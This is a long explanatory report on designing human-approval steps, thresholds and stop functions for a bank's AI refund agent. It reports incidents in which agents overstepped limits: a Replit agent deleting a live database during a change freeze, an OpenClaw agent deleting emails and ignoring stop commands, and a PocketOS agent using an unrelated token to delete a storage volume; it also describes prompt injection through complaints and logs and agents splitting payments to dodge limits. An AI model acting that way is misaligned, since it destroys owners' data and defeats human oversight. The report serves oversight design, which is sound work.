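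A usable instruction might read as follows, with placeholder figures. A complaints handler trained on the current version must approve any payment that would bring the agent's total payments to a customer above 200 euros within seven days. The handler sees the complaint, the disputed transactions and all earlier refunds. If the handler doesn't answer within four working hours, the case goes to their team leader, and the agent still doesn't pay until someone approves. The system records who decided, when and why, and what they had opened. A similar instruction would cover refusals.

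Researchers who try to write such instructions in general terms face similar questions. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), lists several that are still open: when a system should call for a person, which cases should come first, who should review them and how to settle disagreements. The refund bank's instruction should cover disagreements too, since two handlers may see the same complaint differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for documenting oversight, which participants developed at a research seminar and then refined in case studies. A template can't choose the bank's limit, but an empty field makes an omission easier to notice than it would be in prose.

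*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out that requirements can always become more specific, down to a reviewer's particular skills or the maximum length of a shift. To tell when to stop adding detail, the bank could give two engineers the draft instruction and 50 invented refunds, and ask each of them independently which refunds the software should hold. If their lists differ, the instruction isn't finished.

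### What surveys show about practice

Surveys of boards mostly measure how much attention they give AI. Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate* surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries in January and February 2025. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance of AI* (2025) reports that 31% of them said AI was not on the board's agenda, down 14 percentage points from the previous edition, and 17% said their boards discussed it at every meeting. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors of listed companies said they set aside time for AI in full-board meetings. By March 2026, Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) put the share of boards discussing AI at every meeting at 26%, in a survey that had 772 respondents according to the software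 vendor Secure Privacy. The samples differ, so the 17% and the 26% don't establish a trend, though a decline in attention would be surprising.

A board can discuss AI at every meeting without defining "material". For *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, the advisory firm Grant Thornton asked 950 business leaders whether their boards had attended briefings on AI, set expectations for AI policies or governance, and made AI part of their regular oversight. These steps go slightly further than discussion, but only 11% said their boards had taken all three. Even those boards may not have gone into the detail an engineer needs.

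ProSight, a financial industry association, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman surveyed more than 140 senior risk practitioners at banks for *AI in Risk Management from Pilots to Production* (2025). Only 12% of chief risk officers called their framework for governing and approving AI "highly developed", with 17% saying so at larger banks and 10% at banks with less than 50 billion dollars in assets. In an interview, one chief risk officer at a large bank used wording similar to the refund committee's, saying the bank wanted staff to understand AI's risks, "ensuring there is a human in the loop".

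*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, comes closest to addressing the committee's problem. It asked whether organisations had determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". The 92 respondents who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI, and called its value significant, said yes more often than the other 1,429. This may be because clear rules help firms profit from AI, or because profitable firms have more money to spend on rules. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as having determined this, so the refund bank could truthfully have answered yes based on its one sentence.

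Banks don't seem to publish the conditions their committees attach to particular agents, so outsiders can't compare the wording. Interviews are a partial substitute. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), eight of the industry practitioners interviewed wanted human checks "at certain points", which is about as vague as "in the loop". Some organisations were setting up AI teams or councils only after the fact. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), only one of the six German officials interviewed, each from a different agency, mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

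### What developers make of an oversight requirement

There is less evidence on what happens when a requirement reaches engineers. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a small AI company that makes training and support tools for industry. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the EU AI Act. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes assessing them. They noted what they already did about each requirement, proposed further steps, and charted these steps by impact and effort.

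The team concluded that its product already met the requirement on human oversight because users reviewed the output, access controls were in place, and the system took no autonomous actions. Most of the remaining work was to document this with screenshots and diagrams, although the plan also included warnings about automation bias. The team may well have been right, particularly since its products weren't high-risk. But developers at the refund bank could reason the same way. They could connect the agent to the screen where supervisors already approve manual refunds and consider the requirement met, even though the screen doesn't show how the agent reached its proposal.

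The developers rated requirements by who benefits from them. They gave high impact ratings to those that served users or helped with their own work, such as logging, which would let them trace errors that customers reported. Their ratings put formal risk management in a part of the chart labelled "Money Pit", because they thought it served auditors. Afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time. The workshop involved only eight people at one company and was led by a colleague, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Still, the result suggests that putting the reason in the instruction would be a simple improvement. "Show earlier refunds so that the handler can spot a customer who is being paid twice" will probably get more careful work than "show earlier refunds for audit purposes".

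A bank can't yet safely leave this job to a language model. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports that translating legal text into software requirements remains largely manual and error-prone, and cites an earlier study in which a model frequently produced generic requirements. A model given the committee's sentence might produce a longer version that leaves the same details unspecified.

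### Standing rules or a committee with engineers on it

A bank can reduce the loss of meaning by writing standing rules for each risk tier, or by having a committee that includes engineers review each agent. Consultancies tend to favour standing rules, and their accounts are best read as describing what they recommend to clients.

BCG suggests using a short online form to sort each proposed use of AI into one of four lanes. Common low-risk uses go ahead within hours without waiting for approval. Familiar uses with somewhat higher risk take days and reuse controls that have worked before. A team from several departments examines new or high-risk uses in depth, and the company prohibits the rest. BCG thinks the fastest lane could cover at least 75% of requests and the full review 5% to 15%, but gives no data to support these estimates.

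BCG's example of a prohibited use is an agent that can initiate transactions without human approval, runs on a newly adopted model and draws on outside data. The refund agent might fall into the prohibited lane if it paid small refunds without approval, and into the full review if staff approved every refund. A standing rule would thus force the bank to settle the question of approval before anyone built the agent. Product owners may learn which answers lead to the fast lane, so someone has to check a sample of the forms, which uses up part of the time that the rules save.

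Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* takes standing rules further. Each agent gets a structured record, readable by people and software, of its purpose, risks, controls and approvals. AI "risk agents" assess most cases and pass the exceptional ones to human reviewers, and the release software blocks any agent that lacks the required approval. Deloitte sensibly suggests testing whether human reviewers can reach a decision from the record alone, without going back to the owner. The risk agents are harder to accept, because they might overlook the same gap in hundreds of records, and the bank would need people to check their assessments. Deloitte does keep people accountable for those assessments and leaves the riskiest cases to them.

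Case-by-case review is better at catching undefined words, because an engineer in the room can ask "how much is material?" while the committee is still drafting. But it is slow, and the German officials described time-consuming rounds of changes before compliance teams gave approval. BCG reports that several departments often review the same proposal and reach different conclusions, and that some teams then avoid the process and use AI without permission. ProSight's *Reflections on AI Regulation and Other Themes* also says banks' AI governance frameworks are sometimes restrictive and complex, which makes it harder to introduce the more valuable uses.

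The cost depends mainly on the number of agents. If eight members each spend three hours on a case, including the reading, reviewing one agent takes 24 hours of fairly expensive time. That is a small expense for a system that handles 2,000 refunds a day. Reviewing a thousand agents would take 24,000 hours, roughly the working year of 14 people, and Deloitte is already writing for organisations that want to deploy thousands. Few banks could find that many suitable people. In PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, 71% of directors name AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening.

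The refund bank would probably do best to adopt a standing rule that no agent may move money until somebody has answered the seven questions in writing, and to conduct a full review of its first few agents of this kind. Later agents could reuse the answers where the circumstances match. The committee would need to hold a few long meetings at the start, and the bank would gain examples to help it write better rules.

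Either remedy can fail after release. The German officials generally didn't see governance as continuing after a system is approved. The instruction should therefore list the changes that send the agent back for review, such as a new model from the supplier, a new tool or a higher limit. The list should probably also include a rise in volume, since a team that can properly review 300 refunds a day may not manage 600.

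## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

The refund bank's draft instruction is to hold any payment that would bring a customer's seven-day total above 200 euros, but the 200 is a placeholder. The product owner needs a list of everything the agent can do before anyone can replace that number with a reasoned figure, because most of the agent's tool calls don't make payments.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API and judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share may well be higher in a payments department. For example, if the refund agent handles each complaint with ten lookups, one payment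 and one letter, about a sixth of its calls are hard to undo.

### Five properties and four rules

Published lists of factors for deciding which actions must wait for a person overlap a good deal. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) lists an agent's autonomy and the scope and reversibility of its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes confidence, cost and novelty (whether the agent has taken this kind of action in this context before). For the refund agent, five properties are probably enough.

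Harm is the damage a wrong call would do, and who would suffer it. Reversibility usually depends on how much time has passed, because the bank can recall a transfer only for a short time. Reach is the number of customers or systems that one call can affect. A call that edits the template for refund letters moves no money, but it changes every refund letter the bank sends afterwards. Affected rights matter when the call decides something about a person, as a refusal does. Confidence is how likely the call is to be right, and the bank should estimate it from the error rate in similar past cases.

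The product owner then gives each kind of call one of four rules. "Allow" means the call runs at once and the software logs it. "Allow and sample" means the call runs at once, but a person later checks a random share of such calls. "Hold" means the call waits for approval. "Forbid" means the agent has no tool for the action, or the software rejects every attempt. *AgentTrust* (2026) proposes a similar set of verdicts, but with a warning in place of the sample. A sample is more useful to the bank because it produces an error rate.

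It is safer to work out which rule each of the five properties would require on its own, and apply the strictest, than to score the properties and add up the points. A refusal letter costs the bank nothing and reaches one person, so low scores for harm and reach could offset a high score for the effect on that person's rights.

The order in which the software checks the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends everything left over to a person. If an engineer forgets to classify a new tool, the gate holds its calls, and the bank discovers the mistake when it sees the queue. This delays work, but if the software allowed unclassified calls by default, the bank might never notice.

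### Amazon's two ladders

Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, for customers who build agents includes two sets of risk tiers for an agent's actions. The two sets classify some ordinary cases differently. The security page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* bases its tiers mostly on the type of operation, while the reliability page *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases them on impact and reversibility. The table applies both sets to the refund agent, next to the rules the bank might choose.

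| Action | AWS security tiers | AWS reliability tiers | Refund bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's transactions | No approval | No approval | Allow |
| Add a note to the customer's file | One reviewer | No approval, if staff can easily undo it | Allow and sample |
| Pay a refund of 12 euros | Stricter approval | Approval if the bank considers it irreversible; otherwise it may only have to notify staff | Allow and sample |
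| Pay a refund of 400 euros | Stricter approval | Approval | Hold |
| Send a letter that promises money | Stricter approval | Approval | Hold, unless the text is standard and the amount matches the payment |

The security page lists financial transactions among the higher-risk operations without mentioning an amount, so a literal reading would make all 2,000 daily refunds wait for a person. The reliability page allows more discretion, but the bank has to decide whether a 12-euro payment that it can't recover should count as "irreversible". Neither page's criteria include a tier for actions that the agent must never take, such as raising its own refund limit.

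AWS also uses the word "tier" for two other things. An AWS blog post describes tiers T1 to T4, which an agent earns through its track record. Another page of AWS guidance sorts changes to the agent into tiers. It puts new models and increases in autonomy in Tier 3, where a technical lead and a business owner must both approve. That page would cover a decision to raise the refund limit. A bank policy that mentions only "Tier 3" could therefore be referring to the tier of the payment, the agent or the change.

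### Triggers the software can check

An engineer could avoid writing most of these rules by asking a language model whether each action needs approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent system designed for human involvement, includes a prompt for this. The model must answer yes if the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, or if the model is unsure. This approach can handle actions that nobody thought to list, whereas fixed rules can handle them only by holding them all for approval.

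Agents tend to overrate their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each solution was to be correct. For an OpenAI model, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for a Google model, and 61% and 27% for an Anthropic model. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. If the bank required human approval only when such an agent's estimate fell below 70%, most of the failures would pass without review.

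Those models are about a year old and the tasks were in programming, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) still found overconfidence in October, and more reasoning had virtually no effect on it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such estimates can help rank cases even though they are poor probabilities. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed finished work ranked successes above failures only slightly better than chance. The bank could reasonably treat low confidence as an extra reason to hold a refund, but it shouldn't release one because confidence is high.

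A customer can also influence the model by writing in a complaint that "this is a routine correction and needs no approval". AWS therefore advises against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent to decide whether an action needs approval. It recommends fixed logic, with the model's opinion as an optional input. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proposes rules that use the tool call's inputs, facts from the environment and structured information from the history, but don't accept text returned by a tool as evidence.

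Even without manipulation, a model may answer the same question differently each time. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses a model to decide which of its agent's actions may run. Its engineers ran the same test cases repeatedly, and if a case got through six times out of ten, they usually concluded that the written policy was too vague. An auditor at the bank would have trouble with such a trigger, because running it again might not reproduce the decision.

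A clear rule also needs facts from a reliable source. The amount should come from the payment request, and the age of the account from the bank's customer database. If the agent fills in a field such as "complaint type: duplicate fee", the field contains the agent's opinion, even though it looks like a fact. The check should also run outside the agent, so the agent can't skip it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's product does this by intercepting each request between the agent and its tools.

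Fixed rules can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule itself, written in AWS's policy language, permits only amounts under $500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. To avoid this kind of error, the bank should write "at or above 200 euros" and test the rule with 199.99, 200 and 200.01.

### When a review is worth its cost

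For money, a short calculation can replace the argument about what is "material". A review pays for itself when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L is the loss if the error goes through, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and k is the cost of one review. The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing by p and c gives the smallest loss worth reviewing, k / (p × c).

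The refund bank's figures from here on are invented. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch 70% of its errors, and a review costs 3 euros. The break-even point is 3 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 214 euros, which the bank rounds down to a limit of 200 euros.

Each of these figures could be wrong. The review cost of 3 euros is based on six minutes of work at 30 euros an hour, but a reviewer who can concentrate on cases for only five hours is paid for the whole day. If that day costs the bank 250 euros and includes 50 reviews, each review costs 5 euros and the break-even point rises to 357 euros. The loss may also be smaller than the refund. If the agent's typical mistake is to pay twice what the bank owes, only half of the payment is lost, and the limit should be about 429 euros, even at 3 euros a review. The formula also leaves out the cost of handling complaints when reviewers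 reject correct refunds.

The error rate probably differs between groups of customers too. If the agent is wrong in 6% of refunds to accounts less than a month old, the break-even point for those accounts is only 71 euros. The bank could set a separate limit for them, since the software can check an account's age.

The bank needs the sample of small refunds to estimate the error rate. Suppose somebody carefully checks 50 a day and finds 20 errors in the first thousand. The true rate could then plausibly be from about 1% to 3%, which puts the break-even point between 143 and 429 euros. That range is too wide for a committee to usefully debate whether the threshold should be 200 or 220 euros.

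### How many reviewers the limit requires

At six minutes per refund, one person reviewing for five hours a day can check 50 refunds. Checking all 2,000 would take 40 reviewers. If 200 of the refunds are for 200 euros or more, checking only those takes four reviewers, and checking the daily sample of 50 small refunds takes one more.

The other 35 reviewers would cost more than they saved. If the small refunds average 40 euros, checking all 1,800 would cost 5,400 euros a day and prevent about 1,000 euros in losses. If the 200 large ones average 500 euros, checking them costs 600 euros a day and prevents 1,400 euros in losses.

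Four reviewers are enough only on an average day. If 300 large refunds arrive on a Monday, either 100 of them wait until Tuesday or each gets a four-minute review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that worry safety researchers. The bank should decide in advance how many refunds one reviewer may handle in a day, and which refunds go first when more arrive than the reviewers can handle.

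Overloaded reviewers may also catch fewer errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The cases were 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the software sent all of them to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous actions got through. Sending 72% of the actions gave the best result, with 22% of the dangerous ones getting through. No human reviewer took part, and the result depends on the assumed fatigue, so the percentages can't be applied to a bank. But if a bank's reviewers tire in a similar way, lowering the refund limit without hiring anyone could make the review of large refunds worse.

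In Turan's model, an attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. When the policy was cautious and the reviewer tired after 25 cases, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. A fraudster who knew the bank's limit could submit dozens of legitimate-looking complaints just above it before submitting the fraudulent one.

### Where the break-even rule misleads

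If a poor approval screen reduces the catch rate to 30%, the break-even point rises to 3 / (0.02 × 0.3), or 500 euros. The bank would then stop checking refunds between 200 and 500 euros, so the reviewers' worse performance would seem to justify less review.

The arithmetic is right only if the catch rate can't be improved, and the bank has some control over that rate. For the 200 large refunds, raising it from 30% back to 70% would prevent another 800 euros of losses a day, and the bank could spend much of that on a better screen or more time per case. If the catch rate drops, the product owner should therefore look for the cause before changing the limit.

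The rule can also leave losses above the bank's risk appetite. With the same invented figures, reviewing only the large refunds leaves losses of 2,040 euros a day, or about 745,000 a year. Reviewing every refund would still leave about 377,000 a year. If the board accepts at most 200,000 euros a year in losses from payment errors, even 40 reviewers wouldn't be enough. The bank would have to make the agent more accurate or let it settle fewer kinds of complaint.

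The cost rule also assumes that errors don't spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version without this assumption. If a is the share of actions that run without review, h the expected harm from one such action, k again the cost of a review, and β how strongly errors spread, the cost per action is (1 − a) × k + a × h × (1 + β × a). When β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h exceeds k and nothing if h is smaller. When errors spread and h is smaller than k, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (k − h) / (2 × β × h), as long as this is at most 1. In the book's example, harm is a third of the review cost and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

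The refund agent's errors could spread if it used its past decisions as precedents. But reviewing a fifth of the 1,800 small refunds would take about seven people, and nobody at the bank knows β. Stopping the agent from reading its own unreviewed decisions would be cheaper.

The formula's most serious omission is harm to customers' rights. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the bank keeps money it owes, so L is zero or negative for the bank and the formula never justifies a review. It leaves out the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent because of the refusal. The bank could in principle put a price on that harm, but it would be choosing the price of its own mistakes. Refusals therefore need a separate rule that doesn't depend on the bank's losses. For example, the software could hold a refusal for review if the disputed amount is at least 100 euros or exceeds the balance in the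 customer's account. If 100 refusals a day meet this condition, the bank needs two more reviewers.

### Limits on running totals

Ten refunds of 190 euros give a customer 1,900 euros without any single payment reaching the limit. The customer may be a fraudster who has worked out the limit, or the agent may be misreading the same fee every time. The agent may also split a refund of 380 euros in two after learning that larger payments are held.

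The draft instruction's seven-day total prevents this, because the second refund of 190 would wait. A total per receiving account would catch refunds for several customers that all go to the same account. The agent also needs a daily cap across all customers. If unreviewed refunds normally add up to 72,000 euros a day, the bank might hold any further refunds once the day's total reaches 90,000. If the agent started paying twice what it owes, it would reach that cap before two thirds of the day's refunds had gone out. An hourly cap would stop it sooner.

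Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, make the same distinction between limits per action and limits on totals. In their example, an attacker hides instructions to restart a service in a log entry. The agent has permission to restart the service, but repeated restarts keep it unavailable. Their software also counts the tool calls in each task and prompts the agent to reconsider when the number exceeds what 95% of similar tasks needed. In their hardest test, the system as a whole reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Prompting the agent takes few resources, but if the refund bank sent cases over this threshold to a person instead, about 5% of normal complaints would trigger a review. That is 100 a day, or work for two more people.

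Limits on totals are harder to program than they look. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that an ordinary rule in Amazon's product can use only the inputs of the current call, so it can't add up earlier refunds. A newer type of rule can, and an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules cover at most 24 hours and only one session, and the caller chooses the session number. If the refund agent opens a new session for each complaint, ten complaints produce ten separate totals of 190 euros. The program that makes the payments would have to keep the seven-day total in its own database. The agent shouldn't supply the figure, because the limit would then depend on the agent's arithmetic.

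Two payments can also pass the check at the same moment. Suppose a customer has received 150 euros this week, and two complaints each lead to a refund of 40. Both checks read 150 and calculate a new total of 190, but the customer ends up with 230. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this "stale authorization", meaning that the software acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. Handling all payments one at a time would prevent this but delay payments to unrelated customers. The payment program can instead reserve the 40 euros when it checks the first refund, so the second check reads 190. The same problem can arise while a refund waits for approval.

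### Rules about the whole sequence

A total still covers only one kind of action, and some errors appear only in the order or combination of different actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from the proposed call, from cumulative ones, which are evident only when the call is related to earlier events. A payment to a prohibited recipient is a local violation. A payment to an account number that the agent copied from the complaint, without finding it in the bank's records, is a cumulative one, because the payment request would look the same if the number had come from those records.

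*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) expresses such rules in a general form. Each policy is a function, π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1], that returns the probability that an agent's proposed next action, s, would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed in this task. Σ is information about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The function must return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

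One of their policies is meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the organisation. If the proposed action sends data outside, the policy takes the sensitivity level of the most sensitive source the agent has read so far and divides it by the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns zero. Suppose the refund bank uses a scale of 10 and rates its public fee schedule at 1 and a list of transactions that includes payments to a clinic at 8. If the agent has read only the fee schedule, a letter to the customer's lawyer scores 0.1. If it has also read the transactions, the same letter scores 0.8. The software can store the highest level so far and update it after every step, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path.

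Ordinary access rights are a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. They can stop the agent from sending letters at all, but they can't make permission depend on what the agent has read. According to Kaptein and colleagues, instructions in the agent's prompt aren't a case of this function, because such instructions make a bad path less likely without blocking it.

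The software combines the scores of all policies into the probability that the action violates at least one, by multiplying each policy's probability of no violation and subtracting the result from 1. The organisation sets thresholds for three outcomes: the action passes, the software blocks it and ends the task, or the software pauses for a step such as human approval. With many policies, the combined score can be misleading. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, although none of them indicates much of a problem.

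The scores also aren't real probabilities yet. Calibrating them would require many recorded tasks in which people had marked the actual violations, and the developers don't have these. In their own product, the scores indicate how serious a concern is. A bank therefore can't use one as p in the break-even formula. The developers note that most practical policies are yes-or-no rules about the path, which avoid this problem.

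A typical yes-or-no rule requires a policy check before a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested this rule with a sequence in which each call was legitimate on its own. Software that tracked the order of the calls caught the violation, while a check of one call at a time missed it. Developers seem to want such rules. In *FAVA* (2026), 90% of the public code projects examined had instructions for coding agents that depended on order, such as not committing code before running the tests.

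But a rule about order can be too weak. If it requires only that the policy check ran, the agent may pay a refund even when the check found that the bank was not at fault. The rule has to specify the result of the check and the details that must match. In an AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval within the past hour was positive and named the same stock and number of shares. The bank's rule would need to match the customer, account and amount, or an approval for 40 euros could release a payment of 400. A similar rule is needed to stop the agent from paying into an account number taken from the complaint. It would allow payments only to an account that the customer database returned earlier in the task.

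All of this assumes that the agent can act only through the calls that the software checks. Kaptein and colleagues warn that if an agent can run its own code, it might reach the payment system another way, so the refund agent shouldn't be able to do that. They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules. An agent that could read its own scores might find a series of steps that each score just below the threshold.

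New rules can also interact unexpectedly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running them in a mode that only records what they would have done. For the refund bank, two weeks of such records would show how many refunds the limit, the totals and the sequence rules would together hold for review. If they would hold 350 a day instead of 200, the bank would know before the queue exists that it needs seven reviewers instead of four.

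## How an approval step and a stop function work in software

The triggers determine which refunds to hold. Other software then has to hold them, find a reviewer and carry out the reviewer's decision. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "ask a complaints handler before paying 200 euros or more", would take less work but be less reliable. The agent would probably comply most of the time, but Seroter (2026), in *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval*, warns that telling an agent to stop and ask "doesn't guarantee it happens", and at least two people have had such instructions fail with their own data.

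### Two rules that were only instructions

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval, and gave panic as the reason. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the panic explanation is poorly supported, since a model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything. Replit then made changes that do not depend on the agent following instructions. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent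 can only plan.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her go-ahead. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and the instruction got lost. The agent started deleting emails. She typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, without effect, then ran to the computer to stop it.

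Yue's case is more worrying for a bank because her test had gone well. A refund agent might likewise follow its instructions in fifty short test cases, then lose them when handling a complaint with forty attachments.

### One refund of 180 euros

Suppose that at 16:40 on a Friday the refund agent concludes that the bank charged a customer's 180-euro transfer fee twice. It proposes to pay 180 euros back. The customer already received 60 euros on Monday, so the payment would bring the seven-day total to 240 euros, and the bank's draft rule requires approval. In outline, the software could work like this:

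```
when the agent proposes a payment:
    refund_id = complaint number + disputed charge
    facts     = read the bank's own records
    verdict   = check_triggers(payment, facts)     # decide once, then store
    if FORBID: refuse
    if ALLOW:  pay_once(payment, refund_id)
    if HOLD:   save the payment, facts, verdict and fingerprint
               set status = WAITING and an expiry time
               notify the authorised reviewers

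when a reviewer answers:
    lock the request
    reject the answer unless
        the request is WAITING and has not expired
        the reviewer has authority and no part in the case
        the payment on the screen matches the fingerprint
        the customer's records have not changed since
    if APPROVE: set status = APPROVED
                pay_once(saved payment, refund_id)
    otherwise:  store the answer and pay nothing

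when a request expires:
    set status = EXPIRED, pay nothing, give the complaint to a person

pay_once(payment, refund_id):
    if the stop switch is on: pay nothing
    send to the payment system, which accepts each refund_id only once
```

**Proposing.** The agent must not hold any credentials that would let it pay without this program. Otherwise it can bypass the approval step, even without meaning to evade anyone. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, decided to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the founder had created this token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, had safeguards in its dashboard, but the agent called an older interface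 that lacked them, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog. The refund bank should therefore search everything the agent can read for tokens that can move money, whatever their original purpose.

**Checking the triggers.** The software should decide once whether to hold the payment and store the result. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a fault in the company's toolkit for building agents that this would prevent. When an agent resumes after a pause, the toolkit checks the trigger again. If the trigger no longer applies, the toolkit ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even after a rejection. This could easily happen with the 180-euro refund. By the following Tuesday, the earlier 60 euros would be more than seven days old, so the total would be back to 180. If a team leader clicked "reject" that day, the bank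 would pay anyway. LangChain warns engineers that the trigger must give the same result both times, but a limit on a running total may not, because the total can change during the pause.

The software has to save the approval request so that it survives a server restart. Otherwise, a restart over the weekend erases the refund request and nobody knows that the customer is waiting. LangChain offers a simple storage option that keeps requests in memory, but recommends it only for testing. According to another of its pages, LangChain restarts the interrupted step from the beginning after the answer arrives, so any code before the pause runs again. A customer could then get the same "refund under review" email twice. The engineer should put such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

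The software must ask an authorised person, and nobody may approve their own request. For an agent's payment, this rule must exclude the employee who opened the complaint, anyone who recently changed the customer's account details, and the customer. AWS notes that some of its built-in confirmations suit applications whose end user is also the approver. If an engineer put one of these in a customer chat, the software would ask customers to approve their own refunds.

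Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, written for developers who use its agent toolkit, includes an example very close to the refund agent. Reimbursements above 1,000 dollars require "manager approval", but the sample code only checks whether somebody has confirmed, and then reports that a manager approved the payment. A developer who copied it would get a log that records manager approvals for requests that managers may never have seen.

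An approval covers one exact payment. The software calculates a short code, called a fingerprint, from the amount, the recipient's account and the complaint number. If anyone changes one of these after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software asks for a new approval. It also asks again if the bank has since paid the customer anything else, because the reviewer judged the case without knowing about that payment.

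**Expiring.** Under the bank's draft instruction, the case goes to a team leader after four working hours. Suppose the approval request expires if nobody answers within two working days. The bank then doesn't pay, which is consistent with AWS's recommendation to block the action when nobody responds. LangChain waits indefinitely for an answer, so the bank has to build the time limit itself if it uses LangChain. An expired request must not trigger a refusal letter, because nobody has decided that the customer is wrong. The complaint should instead go to an employee who handles it without the agent.

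Suppose the payment system sends the 180 euros but the connection fails before it can confirm the payment. The program has no record of whether the money left, so it has to try again. If it sends the same refund_id, the payment system returns the first result instead of paying a second time. The ID has to come from the complaint and the disputed charge. A new ID for each tool call would prevent double payment when the software retries, but not when the agent does, because the agent makes a new call with a new ID. LangChain describes another way a tool can run twice. If a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools again.

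### What the reviewer sees

A complaints handler opens the request on Monday morning. The agent's summary is accurate but incomplete. In it, the agent recommends returning 180 euros because the bank charged the fee twice. Beside the summary, she sees the customer's complaint, both charges, and all earlier refunds with the reasons for them. One is the 60 euros that a colleague refunded by phone the previous Monday for part of the same fee, so the bank owes the customer only 120 euros.

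She could not have found this on the most basic approval screen. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a guide to its agent framework, the request contains the function's name and inputs. For this refund, it would show "pay refund", 180 euros and an account number, all of which look fine. AWS lists showing only the proposed action as bad practice, and recommends adding the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences. It also advises against making reviewers search raw logs. With six minutes for each refund, the bank should probably put the charges and earlier refunds at the top and the agent's reasoning behind a link.

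Like the facts for the triggers, these records should come directly from the bank's database, not from the agent. The program should save a copy of the whole screen before it notifies anyone, so an auditor can later see what the handler saw.

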